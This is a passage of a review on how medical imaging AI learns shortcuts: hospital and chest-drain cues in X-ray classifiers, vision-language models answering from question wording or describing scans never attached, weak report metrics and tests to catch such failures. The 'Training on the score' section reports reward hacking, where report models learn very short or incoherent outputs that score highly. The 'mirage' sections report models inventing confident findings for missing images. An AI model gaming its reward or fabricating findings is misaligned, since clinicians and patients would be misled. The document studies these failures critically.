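This approach can find a cue that no radiologist can see, which a person checking saliency maps one at a time could not do. The evidence is still correlational, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge. A network might have a good reason to use a brain region that differs between men and women, because Alzheimer's disease could also change that region. In some of the training sets, one combination of sex and diagnosis also heavily outnumbered the rest. The results show what a network can learn from such data, but not how often Alzheimer's networks learn the same thing from ordinary collections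 of scans.

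## Language models that score well without reading the scan

The imaging models discussed so far relied on signals in the image. A vision-language model also receives text, so a user can attach a scan and ask a question about it or request a full report. (The CLIP-type models in the chest-drain studies only match images with text.) A model that is asked a question can also score well by working out the likely answer from the question.

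Developers rank models by scores that are a proxy for the ability to read scans. They count a model's correct answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, or measure how closely its reports resemble a radiologist's. Either score can rise without the model getting any better at reading scans.

### Removing the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short case history and one or more images from radiology, dermatology, pathology or another specialty. The researchers asked each question with its images and then without them. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said require the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without images for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, scored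 below 40% even with images.

| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 questions that need the image, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

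Without images, GPT-5 kept 84% of its NEJM score and 96% of its JAMA score. Much of this may be legitimate, because a doctor can often diagnose a patient from the case history. But it means a high JAMA score is poor evidence that a model can read images.

On the 175 questions whose text contains little more than "What is the diagnosis?", four of the models scored between 34% and 38%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. The case history can't explain these results. GPT-4o scored lowest because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want it to.

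Some of the clues to the correct answer were in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, while its score with images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. If GPT-5 had only memorised the correct answers, it should still have picked them. It was probably using the original options as a set, either because of how they fitted together or because its training data included the full question from the web.

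### Images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. One benchmark was VQA-RAD, a set of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images.

A ratio like this makes the problem look worse than it is because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and guesses at random without it. It will keep 50/70, or 71%, of its score, even though all of its accuracy above chance depended on the image. The next table therefore also measures scores from a baseline of 20%, the score expected from guessing on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 five-option medical questions. The last column is calculated from the researchers' figures.

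| Model | With images | Without images | Share of score kept | Share of margin above guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them, so it gained more from the images than the older Gemini model did. The images added 39.9 points to its score of 37.9 without them, which contradicts the paper's claim that the score without images was larger than the gain from images for every model and benchmark.

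Asadi and colleagues also asked the models 200 questions about images they had not attached, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report, and Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on a brain scan. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than when programs called them directly, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this protection. If an image were lost during upload, a hospital system could therefore receive a plausible report that was not based on any image.

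Checking whether a model admits that the image is missing may not be enough. *Hearsay* (2026) describes cases in which a model said in its explanation that there was no image but still filled in the diagnosis field. Software that read only that field would miss the warning. The invented diagnoses also varied with the patient details in the prompt.

*Mirage* reports an experiment on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The questions and options must therefore contain patterns that predict the answers. But this doesn't show that the leading models used those patterns, and the radiologists hadn't practised on the benchmark's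 questions as the text-only model had.

Asadi and colleagues suggest repairing existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. For MedXpertQA-MM this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. Not all of the deleted questions were faulty, since three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). The procedure also tends to delete easy questions, so the lower score doesn't measure how much of the original score came from textual clues.

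### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. As with X-ray classifiers, the loss depends on the answer and not on how the model reached it. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss that exceeds the lowest achievable loss by

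I(A; V | Q)

This is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the image reveals about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time and the image always shows which answer is correct. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0, and one that ignores it and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33. If the answers were split evenly, the best possible loss without the image would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers are from the question, the less a model can reduce its loss by using the image.

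Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise a model for answering anyway. Ahmed and colleagues added questions paired with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image, and trained the models to decline to answer them. They also trained the models to match each question to its correct image. Across ten base models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

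Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind. In a hospital, this would be another patient's X-ray, which is harder to notice than a blank screen. The training also made models refuse some valid images. Across four training runs, one model refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, and a rate near 25% would be a nuisance in a clinic.

### Swapping the image

One weakness of a removal test is that the score depends on how a model responds when it has no scan to look at. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. For three models that normally used the image, every answer they then gave to questions about whether a finding was present was "no", so their accuracy was the share of those questions for which "no" was correct.

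In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), replacing the images with a blank placeholder reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on Italian medical questions by 27.9%, and that of three other models by 2.4% to 8.5%, according to Lotfinia and colleagues. GPT-4o's larger drop may mean that it used the images more, or it may only reflect differences in how the models answered without them.

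A better test is to replace the scan with a real one that requires a different answer. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 NEJM questions, choosing a new image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle reasoning, but it is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If it had repeated its original answers, it would have scored at most 16.7%, because the 83.3% that were correct before would now be wrong.

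Lotfinia and colleagues ran a more precise version of the test, using yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. For each question that a model answered correctly, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct, and separately with one from another patient for whom the same answer was correct. A model that read every X-ray correctly would change all of its answers after the first swap and none after the second.

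| Model | Answers changed when the correct answer changed | Answers changed when the correct answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 0% | 0% |

The top three models used the image, but not very well. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so its changes had little to do with the finding in question. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medical images, answered "yes" to every question.

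A model that passes the swap test may still be using a shortcut. The researchers matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding, so a model could change its answer about a collapsed lung because the new patient had no chest drain. They also masked parts of the images to see which regions affected the model's answers.

### Raw and balanced accuracy

LLaVA-Med's constant "yes" was correct for 59.7% of the questions it answered about findings. Balanced accuracy exposes this kind of result by averaging the accuracy on positive and negative cases:

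balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A model that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 however common the disease is.

*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (Theocharidou, Tsinaris and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a realistic clinical task. Intensive-care doctors often insert a catheter into a large vein near the heart, then take an X-ray to check that the tip is in the right place and that the procedure hasn't collapsed a lung. The researchers gave 183 of these X-rays to five models and four intensive-care doctors, and compared their answers with the consensus of three radiologists.

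The catheter tip was in an appropriate position in 128 of the 183 X-rays and an inappropriate one in 55, so always answering "appropriate" would be correct 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.1 and MedGemma 1.5 gave that answer for every image, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it for about 98% of them. Raw accuracy was between 0.689 and 0.700 for all five models, which could be mistaken for a mediocre but useful result. Balanced accuracy was about 0.5, and all five missed the same 53 of the 55 badly placed catheters.

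The doctors' raw accuracy was between 0.78 and 0.81, on average only about 0.10 higher than the models'. The average gap in balanced accuracy was 0.25.

All five models also answered that none of the patients had signs of a collapsed lung. This gave them an accuracy of 97%, because only five patients had such signs. Five cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but 183 identical answers from each model are no evidence that it can detect a collapsed lung. The study did not remove or swap the images, so it can't establish whether the models ignored the X-rays or used them and failed to find the catheter tip.

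A model that always gives the same answer can outscore radiologists if that answer is right for enough of the test cases. Lotfinia and colleagues gave three radiologists 80 X-rays that all showed the finding they were asked about. The radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. On a different set of 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and none of the eight systems in the study scored above 73%.

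### Newer models

The newest models in *Mirage* were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Theocharidou and colleagues ran their tests in January 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 179 questions from VQA-RAD and 250 from SLAKE, another radiology benchmark. It used only open-ended questions, so the models couldn't find clues in the answer options. A question's wording can still make some answers more likely than others, and a score with the images attached doesn't show how well the models would score without them.

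### A missing "no"

Developers test report-writing models by comparing each model's report with the one a radiologist wrote for the same scan. The oldest scores count shared words. In a simple version, precision P is the share of words in the model's report that appear in the radiologist's, recall R is the share of words in the radiologist's report that appear in the model's, and the score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). BLEU, a common score borrowed from machine translation, also counts matching runs of words, usually up to four words long, and penalises reports that are too short.

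Suppose the radiologist wrote: "The heart is normal in size. There is no pneumothorax." One model leaves out "no", and another gives the correct findings in different words.

| Model's report | Findings | Word overlap (F1) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The heart is normal in size. There is pneumothorax." | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| "Heart size normal. No collapsed lung." | Correct | 0.50 | 0 |

All nine words of the first report appear in the radiologist's ten-word report, so precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95. The second report shares only four of its six words with the radiologist's and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. Dropping a single "no" from a 100-word report would lower F1 only to 0.995.

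### Scores based on clinical content

Researchers have developed scores that compare the reports' medical content instead:

| Score | How it compares the reports |
|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | Software extracts disease labels from both reports and checks whether they match |
| RadGraph F1 | Software extracts findings, body parts and the links between them, and measures the overlap |
| RadCliQ | A formula combines several other scores to predict how many errors radiologists would count |
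| GREEN | A language model identifies matching findings and errors |

All four can in principle detect the missing "no", because each checks whether a finding is present or absent. That does not mean they agree well with radiologists.

*RadEval* (2025) compared automatic scores with radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors and found GREEN the most reliable. BLEU, which measures word overlap, also did fairly well at ranking different reports for the same scan. No score tracked minor errors.

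BLEU may do well in such comparisons partly because of the reports that researchers choose. For ReXVal, a widely used test of these scores, six radiologists counted the errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 scans. The candidates were existing reports chosen for their high scores on automatic measures of similarity to the original. Reports with a single crucial word missing are probably rare among them. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with ReXVal is not enough to show that a score is reliable in practice.

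*ReportQA* (2026) introduces a score based on questions and answers and tests it on 100 pairs of reports in which two radiologists had marked the errors. The score had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of errors, which was better than GREEN and the other scores tested but accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in errors. *CRIMSON* (2026) found that its score agreed better with radiologists when errors with worse consequences for the patient were given more weight.

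The labelling studies showed that the radiologist's original report is only a proxy for what the scan shows. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists therefore judged both the original and the computer-generated reports against the images.

*RadRef* (2026) presents a score that needs no reference report. Two radiologists counted false findings and omissions in two reports for each of 100 scans, one by a radiologist and one by a model. The score matched their judgment of which report was better for 63% of the scans, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Its correlation with the radiologists on omissions was 0.30. The correlation between the two radiologists was only 0.39, which limits how closely any score could agree with them.

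### Training on the score

Developers increasingly train report-writing models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes reports, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a model on RadGraph F1 raised that score but none of the others, and the model's reports became very short. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows that an incoherent string of common medical terms can score higher on RadGraph F1 than a readable and more useful report. Models trained on RadGraph F1 also did worse on other measures than models trained on BLEU, even though RadGraph F1 is the more clinical score.

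Training on a score doesn't always have this effect. In the 2025 study, training on RadCliQ or on either of two text-similarity scores improved all the measures. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model first trained only on a clinical F1 score, which reached 0.514 while BLEU was 0.046. Adding a BLEU reward in a second phase raised BLEU to 0.097 and left the clinical score almost unchanged at 0.516. However, these are all automatic scores, and several compare the model's report with the same reference. A model that improves on all of them may have become better at reading X-rays, or only better at writing what that hospital's radiologists usually write.

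## Causes the cases share and where they differ

A language model that predicts answers from the wording of a question and an X-ray model that identifies which hospital an image came from are technically very different, but in both cases something other than the disease predicted the answers that developers used for training or testing.

| Model | Intended target | What it used instead | How that got in | Who found it, and how |
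|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | The hospital | Pneumonia was far more common at one training hospital | Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates in the training data |
| Hip fracture | A broken hip | Scanner, department and patient details | Fracture patients took different routes through the hospital | Badgeley and colleagues matched healthy patients to fracture patients |
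| Collapsed lung | An untreated collapsed lung | The chest drain | Many archived X-rays show patients already under treatment | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors |
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 on a chest X-ray | Side markers, patient position and other traces of the source | Positive and negative images came from different collections | DeGrave and colleagues tested on other data and edited images |
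| Knee X-rays | Damage that causes pain | Site, equipment and patient traits for diet; possibly race for pain | Answers differed between sites and groups of patients | Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on an absurd label |
| Race, sex and age | Disease, in every group of patients | Age in some models, probably race in others | Disease rates differed between groups | Brown and colleagues varied how strongly models encoded age and race |
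| Vision-language models | The findings on a scan | The question's wording, the answer options or one fixed answer | Many benchmark answers are easy to guess | Gu, Asadi, Lotfinia and their colleagues removed or swapped the images |

The evidence is strongest where researchers changed the suspected cue and measured the effect, as with pneumonia and COVID-19. It is weakest for knee pain, where it is still unknown whether the network recognised race. According to ZME Science, networks in the diet study could predict race from the same collection of knee X-rays, so the cue was probably available to the pain network too.

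### Care leaves traces in the image

Chest drains and side markers appear in X-rays because of how hospitals treat and image their patients. Medical photographs contain similar traces. One network trained to diagnose skin cancer relied on the ruler that doctors had placed beside cancerous moles for scale.

That example comes from Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, which reports an experiment by Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators. They trained three networks of the same design to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, using 40,561 images of arms and hands from MURA, a public Stanford collection. One network received the original images, another received images with a black box over the markings, and the third received only the markings.

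| Training images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 |
| Markings covered | 0.857 |
| Markings only | 0.638 |

A radiologist also looked at heatmaps for 500 test images. The heatmaps emphasised the markings 89% of the time with the original images, and bones and other anatomy 91% of the time when the markings were covered.

The AUC of 0.638 shows that the markings contain some information about whether an X-ray is abnormal. But the heatmaps probably exaggerate how much the first network relied on them, because a network that used only the markings would have scored about 0.64 instead of 0.844. Covering the markings raised the AUC by only 0.013. Removing a predictive cue would normally lower the score, though, so even this small rise suggests that the markings had kept the network from using some better evidence in the bones.

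Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for the part of a vision transformer that responds to such text. This type of network cuts an image into squares, 196 in this case, and combines them using components called attention heads. Each head assigns the squares weights that add up to 100%. In an X-ray with text in the corner, one of the network's 144 heads gave 34.6% of its weight to a single corner square, whereas an even spread would have given that square 0.5%.

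This head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much weight as the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays from the GitHub COVID-19 collection. The researchers then used software to paint over the corner with realistic texture. The head's weight on the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77.

The original developers had trained this network only on everyday photographs, so it responded to text before it had processed any X-rays. Further training on X-rays barely changed this; the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images.

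It is less clear whether the head affects a diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest diseases. The prediction changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspect heads changed about twice as many predictions, but again no more often for the images with the corner problem. They conclude that other parts of the network also store the text. A simpler explanation is that the diagnosis didn't depend on the text, and the results are consistent with both.

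In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem that did affect the output. They used the NIH and GitHub collections to build a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images and text. The classifier correctly labelled the NIH images negative but labelled many negative GitHub images positive. They attribute these errors to text and annotations that the pre-trained network already detected. The two collections also differ in other ways, but this pattern of errors is what we would expect if the classifier had partly learned to recognise GitHub images.

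### Labels that answer a different question

The emphysema label was an extreme example of the inaccurate labelling common in ChestX-ray14. When Oakden-Rayner checked samples of the images, the share of positive labels he could confirm was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the share given in the collection's documentation. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) also noted problems with the accuracy and clinical interpretation of these labels.

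The labels in the MURA collection also have a serious gap, even though they came directly from radiologists rather than from extraction software, a difference that *MURA* (2017) points out. When Oakden-Rayner compared these labels with the images, the "abnormal" label covered 92% of the cases with a fracture and 85% of those with metal implants, but only 60% of those with visible degenerative joint disease, the gradual wearing down of a joint. The other 40% were labelled normal.

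Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists labelling images leave out findings that don't matter to the patient's care, as they do in written reports. If a doctor only wants to know whether an 80-year-old has broken her wrist, "normal" may be a sensible answer even though her joints are worn. It becomes an error when a developer treats it as a description of everything in the image.

A network minimises the standard loss by predicting, for each image, the share of similar images labelled abnormal. If nothing else in the image shows which worn joints the radiologists called abnormal, the best prediction is 0.60 for a worn joint and 0.92 for a fracture. Even a network that could recognise both perfectly would give worn joints lower scores, and at a threshold of 0.7 it would call every worn joint normal.

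This may partly explain why a network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on MURA had an AUC of only 0.76 for degenerative disease, although worn joints are also harder to see than metal implants. The researchers consider the result unlikely to harm patients because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Similar omissions would be more dangerous if they affected a finding the software was supposed to catch.

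Researchers can also change what a label means when they combine datasets. The two radiologists who checked CheXpert labels for Rafferty and colleagues also checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR. They agreed with 80% and 85% of the "no finding" labels but only 15% and 30% of the "lung cancer" labels. The original label was "lung lesion", which can mean a harmless nodule. Rafferty and colleagues had renamed it, on a radiologist's advice, to match labels across four collections, so some of the disagreement may come from the new name.

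### Why networks learn the easier cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, even when both predict the label. A network is likely to learn to recognize a chest drain before the edge of a collapsed lung, because the drain is a bright line that looks much the same in every patient, while the edge is faint and varies in position.

Gradient starvation explains why a network that has learned an easy cue may never properly learn the lung edge. Training changes the network's parameters in proportion to how wrong its predictions are, so once the easy cue has made the predictions nearly right, little error is left to drive further learning.

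A very small model could give each X-ray the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how visible a drain is and x₂ measures the lung edge. It predicts disease with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the training images, a collapsed lung always has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and a healthy lung always has x₁ = −3 and x₂ = −1. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the drain is three times as conspicuous. If the model assigns probability q to the correct answer, each training step adds 3(1 − q) to w₁ and 1 − q to w₂.

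Both weights start at 0, so q starts at 0.5. The table shows how w₂, the weight on the lung edge, grows when the drain is visible and when it is hidden (x₁ = 0 in every image).

| Training steps | w₂ with drains visible | w₂ with drains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.26 |

After one step with the drains visible, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%, mostly because of the drain. The error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so w₂ almost stops growing. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung and no drain, so x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1. After ten steps, the model trained with visible drains gives this patient a 1% chance of having a collapsed lung, while the model trained with hidden drains gives 91%.

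*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect in a small neural network that sorted points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow gap, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, changing the network's design and using several standard methods against overfitting did not help.

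The paper also proves that, in a simplified network with two interacting features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network that behaves almost linearly during training, so it is only indirect evidence about medical models. To counter the effect, the researchers add a penalty on the square of each score, which discourages extreme confidence and leaves some error to learn from. With this penalty, the network used both coordinates again.

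Real archives contain exceptions, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. A model that relies on drains gets these cases badly wrong, so training on them still teaches it to use the lung edge, though only weakly if they are rare. Gradient starvation, in which a dominant cue keeps a model from learning weaker ones, can also prevent overfitting if the dominant cue is real evidence of disease.

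Some of the seven cases need a different explanation. The knee shows no real sign of beer-drinking, so the beer network had none to neglect. Compression may have removed the fracture lines before the Mount Sinai hip model could learn from them.

### Convenient data and a single average score

Researchers can download hundreds of thousands of labelled chest X-rays, but collecting balanced data from several hospitals is slow and expensive. Rafferty and colleagues say that most recent studies rely mainly on four public collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest), often for both training and testing. These incentives help to explain why most of the COVID-19 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed had no external test, although it is hard to prove that incentives caused any particular failure.

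Duplicate images, a problem in the COVID-19 datasets, also turn up in brain MRI collections. BRISC2025 contains 6,000 brain MRI images from several public sources. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* reports that removing exact copies reduced its 5,000 training images to 4,955, and screening for near-copies reduced them to 3,781. The collection doesn't record each image's source, so the researchers couldn't check the results by source. Dimock reports in *New AI model for brain tumor detection tackles a hidden data problem* that a Northeastern University team found duplicates in many commonly used brain-tumour datasets.

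Publishing a single average score for each model makes such problems easier to miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious diseases are often rarer than mild ones, so an average may mostly reflect the cases that matter least. Rafferty and colleagues give an example of how much an average can hide. These are the AUCs of one network design on internal tests, averaged over six labels:

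| Collection | All patients | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.597 | 0.883 | 0.746 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.612 |
| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.682 | 0.966 | 0.824 |

The researchers attribute the low scores to a shortage of younger and older patients in the training data, but this explanation only partly fits. In PadChest, patients over 65 make up 63% of the cases, twice the share of the middle group, yet their AUC is much lower. Some groups are also small. The PadChest test set had only about 130 X-rays of patients under 40, and the researchers' whole PadChest sample had 48 images of a collapsed lung.

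### The dataset matters more than the network design

Rafferty and colleagues trained seven network designs on each of the four collections and tested every resulting model on all four. They conclude that the drop in performance on external tests depended more on which collections they used than on the design. Their paper doesn't break down the variation, but an analysis of variance on their 84 external AUCs gives these shares:

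| Source of variation in external AUC | Share |
|---|---|
| The pair of collections used for training and testing | 63% |
| The network design | 5% |
| How a particular design did on a particular pair, including chance | 32% |

The average AUC for a pair of training and test datasets ranged from 0.51 (trained on ChestX-ray14, tested on CheXpert) to 0.82 (trained on ChestX-ray14, tested on PadChest). The average for a design ranged only from 0.57 to 0.66.

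The figures support the conclusion, but the 32% is too large to ignore. Among models trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, the AUC ranged from 0.485 to 0.860 depending on the network design. A developer might have done much better with a different design, but none was reliably the best, so it would have been hard to choose one. All seven designs were convolutional networks, so the result may not apply to vision transformers.

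The comparison also doesn't show which features of the datasets caused the failures. The researchers used only back-to-front X-rays, so the models can't have failed because of differences in the view. Differences in labelling software are also a less likely explanation, because the same software labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, yet models trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUC of only 0.52 on CheXpert.

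The thresholds transferred even worse than the rankings. One model trained on PadChest had an AUC of 0.642 on CheXpert. At the thresholds chosen on PadChest, its sensitivity was 0.997 and its specificity 0.005, so it gave nearly every patient all six labels, including "no finding". A difference in brightness or file preparation might have shifted all the scores at once, but the study didn't test this.

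### Beyond plain X-rays

A brain MRI scan is a stack of images called slices, and some public datasets contain only slices that somebody selected. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. They suggest that the radiologists' choice of slices revealed the tumour's class.

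*Content-Based Image Retrieval Using Spatial Layout Information* shows how this could happen. For its brain-tumour collection, researchers took the slice in which each tumour looked largest, along with one to ten neighbouring slices. Pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain, so their slices will show that region even if someone blanks out the tumour. Location is legitimate evidence of tumour type, and radiologists use it too. But a program given a whole hospital scan would first have to find the tumour, which a person had already done in this dataset.

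Preparing the images can also introduce a cue. Brain MRI researchers usually use software to remove the skull from the image. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that a network performed better on these images than on the originals, and argues that removing the skull had led it to rely on the brain's volume. The study's preprint, *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025), compared eight versions of the input, one greyscale and three black-and-white, each with and without the skull.

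The Alzheimer's case is borderline because the disease does shrink the brain, but the network may depend on an outline drawn by software. *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) found that the shape of the brain could reveal which database a scan came from, and that aligning the scans to a common shape removed the effect.

There is less evidence from CT, mammography and ultrasound. The studies that predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and heart ultrasound show that these images contain cues to race, but not that a disease model used them. Some of the COVID-19 models that Roberts and colleagues rejected were designed for CT. The problem probably extends to other kinds of scan, but these results don't show how often it occurs.

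### Cues that vanish and cues that persist

A model that relies on one hospital's side markers will lose accuracy at a hospital that doesn't use them, and an external test will show the drop. Similarly, the clues in a benchmark's answer options disappear when a doctor types her own question.

A model that relies on chest drains could pass the same test at ten hospitals if most of the test cases had drains, and still do badly in an emergency department.

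Other cues are present across hospitals but predict different things. A front-to-back X-ray is often a sign of a sicker patient, but at Stanford these X-rays were less likely to have a pneumonia label. The link between age and disease can also differ between hospitals.

Label errors can also be local or widespread. Mistaking air under the skin for emphysema is a fault of one labelling program, so a test set labelled differently could expose it. But if radiologists at many hospitals leave out findings that the referring doctor doesn't need, an external test labelled from their reports will mark a model correct when it leaves out the same findings.

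## Tests that would have caught the failures

No single test would have caught all seven failures, because only some of the cues and label errors disappear at a new hospital. In this table, a test exposes a failure if it would have given the developer a clear reason to doubt the model, even without revealing the cue. Some entries are inferences, because researchers haven't tried every test on every model.

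| Test | Would have exposed | Could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test on unseen images | None of the shortcuts | All of them, because the test images contain the same cues |
| Radiologist checks a sample of images against their labels | The "emphysema" label; drains in most images of a collapsed lung | Contrast, sharpness, traces of race |
| Baseline that ignores the image | Pneumonia, hip fracture, COVID-19; language models that always give one answer | Drains, unless someone has recorded them |
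| Site prediction | The risk of a shortcut in the pneumonia, hip and COVID-19 data | Whether the disease model uses the site |
| External test | Pneumonia, COVID-19 | Drains, and other cues that hospitals share |
| Matched test set | Hip fracture | Cues that nobody recorded; COVID-19, if one source has no healthy patients to match |
| Error audit, with scores for each subgroup | Collapsed lung; unequal errors by race, sex and age | Dangerous cases too rare to form a pattern |
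| Negative control | The diet networks | Use of race in the pain network, unless the control label also varies with race |
| Reliance test, which varies the cue's link to disease or how strongly the model encodes it | Pneumonia; age and race | Any cue without labels |
| Removing or swapping the image | Language models | Shortcuts within the image |
| Masking part of the image | COVID-19, and probably pneumonia | Cues in the part left visible |
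| Editing one feature | COVID-19; drains, if the edit is realistic | Cues that nobody thinks to edit |
| Automated subgroup search | Collapsed lung | Small groups, and cues present in nearly every case |
| Saliency map | Side markers | Contrast, traces of race, the wrong feature in the right place |

### Hiding the lungs, or everything else

If a network can still detect a lung disease when the lungs are blacked out, it must be using something else in the image. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) applied this idea in the first months of the pandemic, in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, using X-rays from the NIH, CheXpert, the pediatric pneumonia collection and the GitHub COVID-19 repository. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central square of 300 by 300 pixels, and trained a network to identify which collection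 the image came from.

The network could distinguish the COVID-19 repository from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.928, from CheXpert with 0.987 and from the children's X-rays with 0.993. If all the COVID-19 images in a dataset come from the repository and all the others come from one of these collections, a network could "detect" COVID-19 equally well with most of the lungs hidden. Equalising the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions lowered the three AUCs only slightly, to between 0.921 and 0.974.

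Maguolo and Nanni then tried to build a fairer test by leaving one of the other collections out of training and using it for the COVID-negative test images. With the lungs still hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. They got 0.68 with the NIH images left out, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 with the children's X-rays. The 0.36 is no better than the other results, because it is also well away from 0.5.

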